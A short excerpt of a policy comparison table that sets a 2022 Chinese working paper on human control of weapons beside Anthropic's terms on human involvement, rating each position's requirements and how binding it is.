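| Chinese working paper, 2022 | Human control throughout, for acceptable weapons | No | Suspension at any time, for acceptable weapons | Implied | Negotiating position |
| Anthropic's terms | Some human involvement | Not specified | Not specified | Not enough on its own | Contract, if the buyer accepts it |
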